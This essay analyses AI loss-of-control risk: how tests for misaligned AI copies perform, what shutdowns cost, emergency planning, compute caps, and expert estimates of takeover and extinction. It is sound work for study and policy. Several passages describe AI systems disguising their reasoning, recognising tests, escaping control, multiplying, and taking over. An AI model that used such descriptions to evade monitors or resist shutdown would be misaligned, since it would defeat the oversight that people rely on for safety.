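The test catches 9,500 misaligned copies and misses 500. It also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 aligned copies, so only 16% of the 59,000 flagged copies are misaligned. Most flags from this seemingly very accurate test are false alarms because aligned copies far outnumber misaligned ones.

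Testing twice can reduce the false alarms or the misses, but not both.

| Rule for stopping a copy | Copies stopped | Share of those that are misaligned | Misaligned copies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails one test | 59,000 | 16% | 500 |
| It fails both of two tests | 11,500 | 78% | 975 |
| It fails at least one of two tests | 106,500 | 9% | 25 |

These figures hold only if the two tests make independent mistakes. If both depended on reading a model's written reasoning, a copy that could disguise its reasoning would probably pass both, and the second test would add little.

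The right rule depends on what a missed copy could do. If the worst outcome is a few fraudulent invoices, a company should avoid false alarms by stopping only the copies that fail both tests. If one copy could release a pathogen, even 25 misses may be far too many. Copies that have escaped their developer's control can also multiply. If each left 1.2 successors per period on average, 500 copies would grow back to 10,000 within 17 periods.

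People also wouldn't easily notice that a test was getting worse. Suppose the misaligned copies learned to recognise the test, so that it caught only half of them. The number of flagged copies would fall from 59,000 to 54,500, which might look like a slight improvement, but the number of misaligned copies it missed would rise from 500 to 5,000. To notice the change, testers would have to plant copies they already knew were misaligned and count how many the test caught.

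The same test becomes less adequate as the number of copies grows. If there were ten million copies and 1% were still misaligned, the test would miss 5,000 of them instead of 500. To keep that number at 500, it would have to catch 99.5% of the misaligned copies.

The example also assumes that each copy reliably belongs to one group or the other. This is reasonable if different companies have fine-tuned their copies differently, but no test could sort copies with identical weights, such as those of Claude Mythos 5. People would have to judge such a model as a whole, and withdrawing it could mean switching off hundreds of thousands of copies at once.

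### What a shutdown would cost

If people can't sort the systems, they could switch them all off. In the example, that would stop 99 aligned copies for every misaligned one, compared with about five if people stopped only the copies that failed one test. It might still be worth doing if the danger were great enough. As a rough rule, a shutdown that is sure to work is worthwhile when

chance of catastrophe without it > cost of the shutdown ÷ harm from the catastrophe

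Suppose a shutdown today would do a thousandth as much harm as the catastrophe, and this harm doubles each year as people come to rely on AI. The numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the standard of proof for justifying a shutdown could rise.

| Years from now | How likely a catastrophe must be to justify a shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 6 | 6.4% |
| 9 | 51% |

In the tenth year, the shutdown would do more damage than the catastrophe. If the shutdown had only a 50% chance of working, the percentages would double and that point would come a year earlier. The evidence of danger would have to become hundreds of times stronger for a shutdown to remain justified, and a misaligned system that stayed quiet would provide very little of it.

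It is hard to say how far along this path the world is now. AI writes 80% of Anthropic's approved code, but figures like this measure how much people use AI, not how badly they would manage without it. A bank whose staff use a chatbot to draft letters could give it up tomorrow, unless it had closed the department that used to write them. Anthropic still employs engineers who can program, so shutting off AI there would slow work severely but probably not cause a collapse.

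Dependence can make a technology impossible to switch off without anyone deciding that it should be, as happened with the internet. Forty years ago, hardly anyone would have noticed if the internet had stopped working. Vermeer now expects an unprepared shutdown to cause massive economic harm, because finance, public safety, traffic control and industrial equipment all rely on it.

Gruetzemacher sorts emergency measures into three classes by how much disruption they cause. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures disable whole regions of a cloud service, parts of the network or fleets of robots. Class 2 measures shut down power and production, and would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. He would reserve Class 2 measures for when people are about to lose control permanently. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 mostly interrupted training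 and testing, so they were far less disruptive than withdrawing systems that hospitals use every day.

People can also prepare for a shutdown so that it does less harm. In the example, halving the harm would delay every threshold by one year. Gruetzemacher suggests stronger food and medicine supplies and backup power, which would also be useful in other disasters. Leaders who expected a shutdown to be survivable would be more willing to order one, and a misaligned system planning a takeover would have to take that into account. This seems one of the more practical proposals, though harm that doubles every year would soon cancel out a single round of preparation.

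People may have to share power with AI systems if removing them would require too great a sacrifice. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with so many backup copies that people could get rid of them all only by destroying every computer or switching off the internet. A compromise might confine the system to some limited area. He doubts this would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would keep looking for ways to expand, and people would have given up their best chance to stop it.

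### Planning before an emergency

Most published plans are for emergencies that somebody would notice. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes later guidelines for generative AI providers, which define four levels of severity and cover prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. But Chinese rules have so far focused on harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes, and measures to prevent a catastrophe during development are still rudimentary.

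Rules in the European Union, California and New York centre on safety frameworks, in which developers set out how they will test their models for dangerous capabilities and what precautions they will take. The rules also set deadlines for reporting incidents. The European Union's code of practice allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. These deadlines are short for government, but they have no effect until a developer realises that its own system is responsible.

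A report also has to lead to action. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. If officials have to debate during an incident whether it is serious enough to trigger a response, they could easily use up the whole self-exfiltration window.

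No single government can control an AI system that has spread abroad, so countries would have to act together. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends drafting treaties in advance so that leaders don't have to negotiate from scratch during a crisis. A gradual transition would leave years for such talks, but each year every country would have more to lose from restricting AI, particularly if it suspected that its rivals would cheat.

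Experts weren't hopeful even about national laws. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 US-based specialists assessed 11 kinds of measures in early 2025. They had limited optimism about most of them and became more sceptical over three rounds of questions. The incidents of 2026 may have changed some minds since then, but the main federal response was still a voluntary accord.

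One advantage of limiting computing power is that large data centres are hard to hide. A government could cap the size of training runs, or require cloud companies to know who is renting thousands of chips. Better training methods would gradually weaken a fixed cap. Cunningham and colleagues list two rates of improvement. At the lower rate, 3.5-fold a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 670 in four years. At the higher rate, tenfold a year, it would take ten. The largest data centres would still produce the strongest models, so a cap could restrict those models to a few organisations for longer than it could restrict today's capabilities.

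Whoever enforced such limits would have great power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in among the main dangers of advanced AI, along with loss of control. Letting one government decide who could run AI might reduce the risk of an AI takeover but increase the risk that the government abuses its power. Shared inspection by several countries would reduce this second risk but make decisions slower.

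The measures differ most in what brings their usefulness to an end.

| Measure | Against a sudden takeover | In a gradual, mixed transition |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment before release | The best protection, but it has to work before a system is capable of taking over | Useful for every new model, though people can still become dependent on aligned systems |
| Detection | Works until a system can hide its aims from the tests | Works partly throughout, with more misses as copies multiply, and may overlook slow erosion |
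| Shutdown | Works until the system spreads beyond computers that people can identify | Works until people can no longer afford to live without the systems |
| Limits on computing power | Work while dangerous systems need large, visible data centres | Slow the growth in numbers until efficiency improves or the economy depends on more computing |
| International agreement | Has to be in place beforehand, because there is no time to negotiate | Possible for years, but harder as countries gain more from AI |
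| Emergency response | Most useful in the short window before a system spreads, and unreliable afterwards | Useful against sudden failures along the way, and weak against a loss of control that has no obvious beginning |

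## How bad is each outcome, and how likely do researchers think it is?

Losing control of AI could end in very different ways. People could die out, or they could survive without power, much as wild animals do on land that people manage. They could also keep a lasting share of influence, for example by owning part of the economy and having a say in laws, while AI systems made most other decisions. Many people wouldn't call that last outcome a catastrophe.

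*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates extinction, the permanent loss of civilisation and irreversible disempowerment, and points out that even an enormous catastrophe isn't existential if people recover from it:

chance of permanent loss = chance of catastrophe × (1 − chance of recovery)

If a sudden AI attack had a 10% chance of happening and people had an 80% chance of recovering from it, the chance of permanent loss would be 2%. A gradual loss of control involves no attack, so anyone who calls it existential has to explain why people could never regain the control they gave up.

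### Would anyone survive?

Clarke and Martin argue that people's chances depend on how far the systems' goals are from what people want. Suppose AI systems try to improve dozens of measures, such as reported happiness, health and wealth. Mass deaths would show up in those figures, so the systems couldn't get away with killing people until they could fake all the figures, which delays the point of no return. Clarke and Martin put the chance that such systems would leave some people alive at perhaps 50:50, though mostly without power.

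That point comes sooner if the systems have cruder goals. Clarke and Martin consider extinction the only likely outcome of Critch's Production Web, in which systems only maximise output. Systems with goals unrelated to their training objective could act earliest, because they wouldn't have to keep things looking good.

The ordering is plausible, but the 50:50 figure is a guess. A system with an unrelated goal might also care a little about people, and Christiano thinks their survival would depend mainly on whether it did. A little concern might be enough, because a system that ran the whole world could keep people alive with a very small share of its resources.

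Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that a misaligned takeover would kill about half of the people alive, on average, and have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. He calls the topic very speculative. One critic expects about 89% of people to die, partly because an AI willing to spare people might change its goals after a surprising discovery.

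Some of the deaths would come from the takeover itself. A system that has to fight for control might use a pathogen or start a nuclear war, whereas systems that people had already put in charge would have less need to. So a sudden takeover would probably kill more people in its first year. We can't infer much from that about later decades, when AI systems that came to power by either route might have a use for the land and energy that people depend on.

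### Does the path matter if AI ends up in charge?

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think the speed of AI development matters little. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, from If Anyone Builds It, they say they are predicting endpoints, not pathways. AI might become dangerous within six months, or it might stall for six years until somebody has a crucial insight, which then takes another six years to mature. In both cases, they expect that AI will keep improving, people won't be able to improve themselves fast enough to keep up, and AIs will gain more and more power.

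Yudkowsky and Soares place the point of no return at the moment when any collection of AIs could take the planet's resources for itself. After that, they argue, the future goes badly unless some part of that collection cares deeply about "happy, healthy, free people".

They are right that arriving slowly doesn't make a superintelligent system any weaker. But they assume that AI will keep improving until it can take over. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's, for similarly assuming uninterrupted progress. Halting AI development partway would change the endpoint, and a slow path gives people more chances to do that.

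The path could also affect whether any of the AIs care about people. A mixed population might well include some that do, whereas a single misaligned system either cares or doesn't. The caring systems could make a big difference in a mixed transition, but only if they had enough power to make the others respect their wishes.

### A smooth takeoff that still ends badly

The LessWrong essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* accepts almost every optimistic assumption: superintelligent systems turn out somewhat nice, experiments on weaker systems give useful evidence, defences catch runaway AI, and an early agreement protects the Earth. But it also assumes that nobody fully solves alignment and that no single authority is in charge. Its author still expects most biological humans to die, or die out, within about 10 to 80 years, and thinks 80 years is very unrealistic.

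The danger is again that selection favours the digital minds that expand fastest. At first this does little harm because the solar system has plenty of unused material. Once that runs out, these minds have an incentive to use the protected Earth. Minds that think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people could go through many generations in a year. Even if the systems that made the agreement were sincere, their successors might not honour it.

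The essay borrows an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, who calls the present "the dream time". For most of history, population grew to match the food supply and most people lived near subsistence. In the last few centuries, wealth has grown faster than population, leaving a surplus for things like helping outsiders. AI systems that could copy themselves freely might multiply until that surplus was gone.

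Systems that cared about people could avoid this by jointly building a permanent safeguard while they were still dominant. It would have to be powerful enough to stop any dangerous expansion, with the judgment to allow the many harmless new things. The author accepts that this would solve the problem but doubts that it would happen by default.

This is a serious objection to the idea that a good start is enough. It fits Lo and Zhao's finding that self-sacrificing helpfulness fades unless the helper gets something in return. The essay's dates are much less well supported, because it doesn't calculate them and its author admits to a lot of uncertainty. They depend on how quickly AI uses up the solar system and how well the defences hold. One reader pointed out that if people could defend a region of space perfectly, they could lose the rest of the universe without dying out.

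### Could people live tolerably without power?

Hanson expects a similar kind of evolution but seems to find it much more acceptable. According to the essay, he asks critics whether they are against anything ever changing. Preventing such changes would require an authority that could police everyone forever, and might also stop many valuable things from developing.

Another reader defended "muddling through", which means dealing with problems as they appear. Somebody who saw an early steam engine in 1712 could not have foreseen electricity, nuclear weapons or the internet, so a detailed plan for a permanently good industrial future would have failed and might have made things worse. The reader didn't claim that muddling through is likely to work for AI, only that concentrating power now could lead to an inescapable authoritarian future. The argument supports caution about grand plans, but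 it offers little reassurance about where a gradual transition would end.

In the more hopeful case, the people or systems in charge would be so rich that they could support everyone else with a tiny fraction of their wealth. They might also prefer trade to conflict, at least while they still relied on the same laws as everyone else. But they might choose not to be generous, and anyone living on their support would have no way to insist on it. One reader compared the best version of this future to life as a house pet, where some owners are better than others.

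People who agree on what will happen may still disagree about how bad it is. One AI safety leader who answered a survey in 2026 wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still strongly influenced it, even if people as they exist today were gone. Anyone who mainly wants their children to live long lives would probably judge that future very differently.

### A survey that separated the paths

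The clearest attempt to compare the paths dates from August 2020, when *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021) asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. Seventy-five replied. A draft of the full results gave these averages, which don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

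| Cause of the catastrophe | Average probability |
|---|---|
| A single system quickly becomes superintelligent | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1: systems pursue measurable goals and people lose influence | 18% |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2: influence-seeking systems fail catastrophically | 16% |
| War between people, or deliberate misuse of AI | 26% |
| Other causes | 25% |

The two scenarios with a gradual takeoff total 34%, about twice the figure for sudden superintelligence. But part 2 of *What failure looks like* can end in a rapid collapse. If it counts as a sudden takeover, the sudden scenarios total 32% and the remaining gradual one 18%. The ranking therefore depends on whether one classifies scenarios by how they begin or how they end.

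The outcomes weren't equally bad either. Part 1 only required people to lose *some* influence permanently, while part 2 required extinction or the loss of all influence. Because the survey assumed a catastrophe had happened, it couldn't show how likely one was.

The respondents disagreed widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and the median confidence was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. In the published summary, the average for each of the five named scenarios is between 15% and 18%, which doesn't fit a combined 26% for war and misuse. Differences of a few points between these estimates therefore mean very little.

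The survey also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for sudden superintelligence since entering the field. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett note that some may have done so because they now thought another catastrophe would happen first. The survey predates ChatGPT and the AI agents of 2026, so the same researchers might answer quite differently today.

### What newer estimates combine

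More recent surveys show how worried people are more clearly than they show which path worries them. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Before the Harvard event on existential risk that the paper studied, audience members gave a mean of 50.5%, but they had chosen to attend such an event and were asked a slightly different question.

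In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields answered a similar question before a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause, was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The combined figure doesn't show how likely respondents think each outcome is, or whether they expect humans to lose control in a week or over 30 years.

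Individual estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, are even harder to compare. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists over 95% for Yudkowsky, 50% for Hinton and 10–25% for Amodei. Amodei's figure includes harm that people cause by misusing AI, so it isn't an estimate of AI takeover. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed experts to find out why such estimates differ so much. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) write that some experts see AI as a tool that people can control and others see it as an agent that they can't.

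A person quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) calls such numbers a "gut feeling". The numbers also refer to future systems. According to the same article, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

Growiec and Prettner break p(doom) into parts. In their simplified account, doom requires that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives and then takes over. That AI can be misaligned from the start, or it can start out aligned and later fail to correct its goals when circumstances change. They illustrate this with several sets of made-up numbers, two of which give almost the same total p(doom).

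| | All four chances even | AI certain to arrive, takeover less likely |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives | 50% | 100% |
| It takes over | 50% | 30% |
| It is misaligned from the start | 50% | 30% |
| If aligned at first, it goes wrong later | 50% | 50% |
| Catastrophe from initial misalignment | 12.5% | 9% |
| Catastrophe from later failure | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| Total | about 19% | about 20% |

Initial misalignment accounts for two-thirds of the risk in one case and less than half in the other. The example shows how two people with the same p(doom) could have very different fears, although later failure isn't the same as a gradual takeover, since the AI is already in charge by then. Growiec and Prettner say that, as far as they know, nobody has asked experts to estimate the four parts separately.

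### Two more detailed estimates

Critch is one of the few people to have put separate numbers on an early loss of control and a gradual one. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, he gives a 35% chance that people will lose control of one of the first AGI systems in a way that leads to extinction. He adds a 50% chance that people will survive that stage but gradually cede control of the Earth and die out through pollution, resource depletion, war or a combination of these. That leaves a 15% chance of survival. He expects most of the gradual risk to arise between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

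Critch puts the chance that humanity survives the early danger at 65%, and the chance that it survives that danger but dies out later at 50%. He therefore gives people who survive the early danger about a 77% chance of dying out later (50 ÷ 65).

His reason is partly that he expects 1–10% of people to accept AI as humanity's successor and to gain power as the economy comes to need people less. Perfectly obedient AI wouldn't prevent this, because it would obey these people too. He bases the range partly on conversations with hundreds of AI developers, and thinks that more than 1% of developers, perhaps as many as 10%, hold this view. However, conversations with colleagues aren't a representative sample.

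One reader objected that the technology needed for a fully automated economy would also make it easy to kill everyone quickly, so there might not be time for a slow extinction. Another noted that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power. If AI helped them recognise the danger and agree on a solution, they would have years to act. This seems a good reason to doubt that the risk from the gradual path is as high as 77%, although agreeing on a solution is easier than getting every country to adopt it.

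Christiano's estimates from 2023 are much lower and separate the outcomes differently.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems that people build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter AI that they build does | 7% |
| Most people die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most people die for other reasons around the time powerful AI arrives | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI | 46% |

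The rows overlap, since the 46% consists of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for other deaths and another 15% for mistakes such as creating a permanent dystopia. Christiano thought that about half of takeovers would kill most people, and that a takeover might not produce an objectively terrible future. He put more of the risk on the first systems than on their successors, whereas Critch put more on what happens after the first systems. Their figures don't directly contradict each other, because Critch was estimating extinction and Christiano was estimating takeover. Christiano also said his answers changed from day to day and had about half a significant figure of precision.

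Some researchers worry about both paths but don't estimate the risk of each separately. One researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, says people could lose all power and die out, either quickly through a rogue AI or gradually. The researcher thinks such an outcome could be more likely than not.

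### How the ranking can turn

"More dangerous" has several meanings, so even precise estimates wouldn't produce a single ranking. Suppose the world will take one of two paths. On the sudden path, AI systems attempt an early takeover, which may fail. On the mixed path, aligned and misaligned systems spread for years. Severity runs from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst outcome), and all the numbers are invented.

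| | Probability of the path | Chance of catastrophe on that path | Severity | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden path | 20% | 60% | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| Mixed path | 80% | 25% | 0.7 | 0.14 |

The sudden path would be much worse if it happened, with an expected loss of 0.6, compared with 0.175 for the mixed path. But the mixed path contributes slightly more to the total risk, mainly because it is four times as likely.

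A small change to any one of the inputs would make the sudden path the larger contributor.

| Input to change | Value in the example | Sudden path contributes more if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sudden path (the mixed path makes up the rest) | 20% | Above about 23% |
| Chance of catastrophe on the sudden path | 60% | Above 70% |
| Chance of catastrophe on the mixed path | 25% | Below about 21% |
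| Severity of a catastrophe on the mixed path | 0.7 | Below 0.6 |

The experts' estimates differ by far more than these margins.

Severity also depends on what people value. If someone counts only deaths, and half of the population would survive a catastrophe on the mixed path, its severity falls to 0.5 and its expected loss to 0.10, below the sudden path's 0.12. Someone who considers a permanent loss of control as bad as extinction would set the severity at 1 and get an expected loss of 0.20. But a sudden takeover might also kill only half of the population. For someone who counts only deaths, its expected loss would then be 0.06, and the mixed path would again be worse.

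The ranking can change if the same outcomes are classified differently. In the example, the mixed path leads to catastrophe in 20% of possible futures. Suppose a quarter of those catastrophes, or 5% of all futures, end in a sudden takeover with a severity of 1. Counting them as sudden raises the sudden-takeover total from 0.12 to 0.17 and lowers the mixed total from 0.14 to 0.09, while the overall risk stays at 0.26. Reclassifying just over one in 20 of the mixed path's catastrophes would be enough to reverse the ranking.
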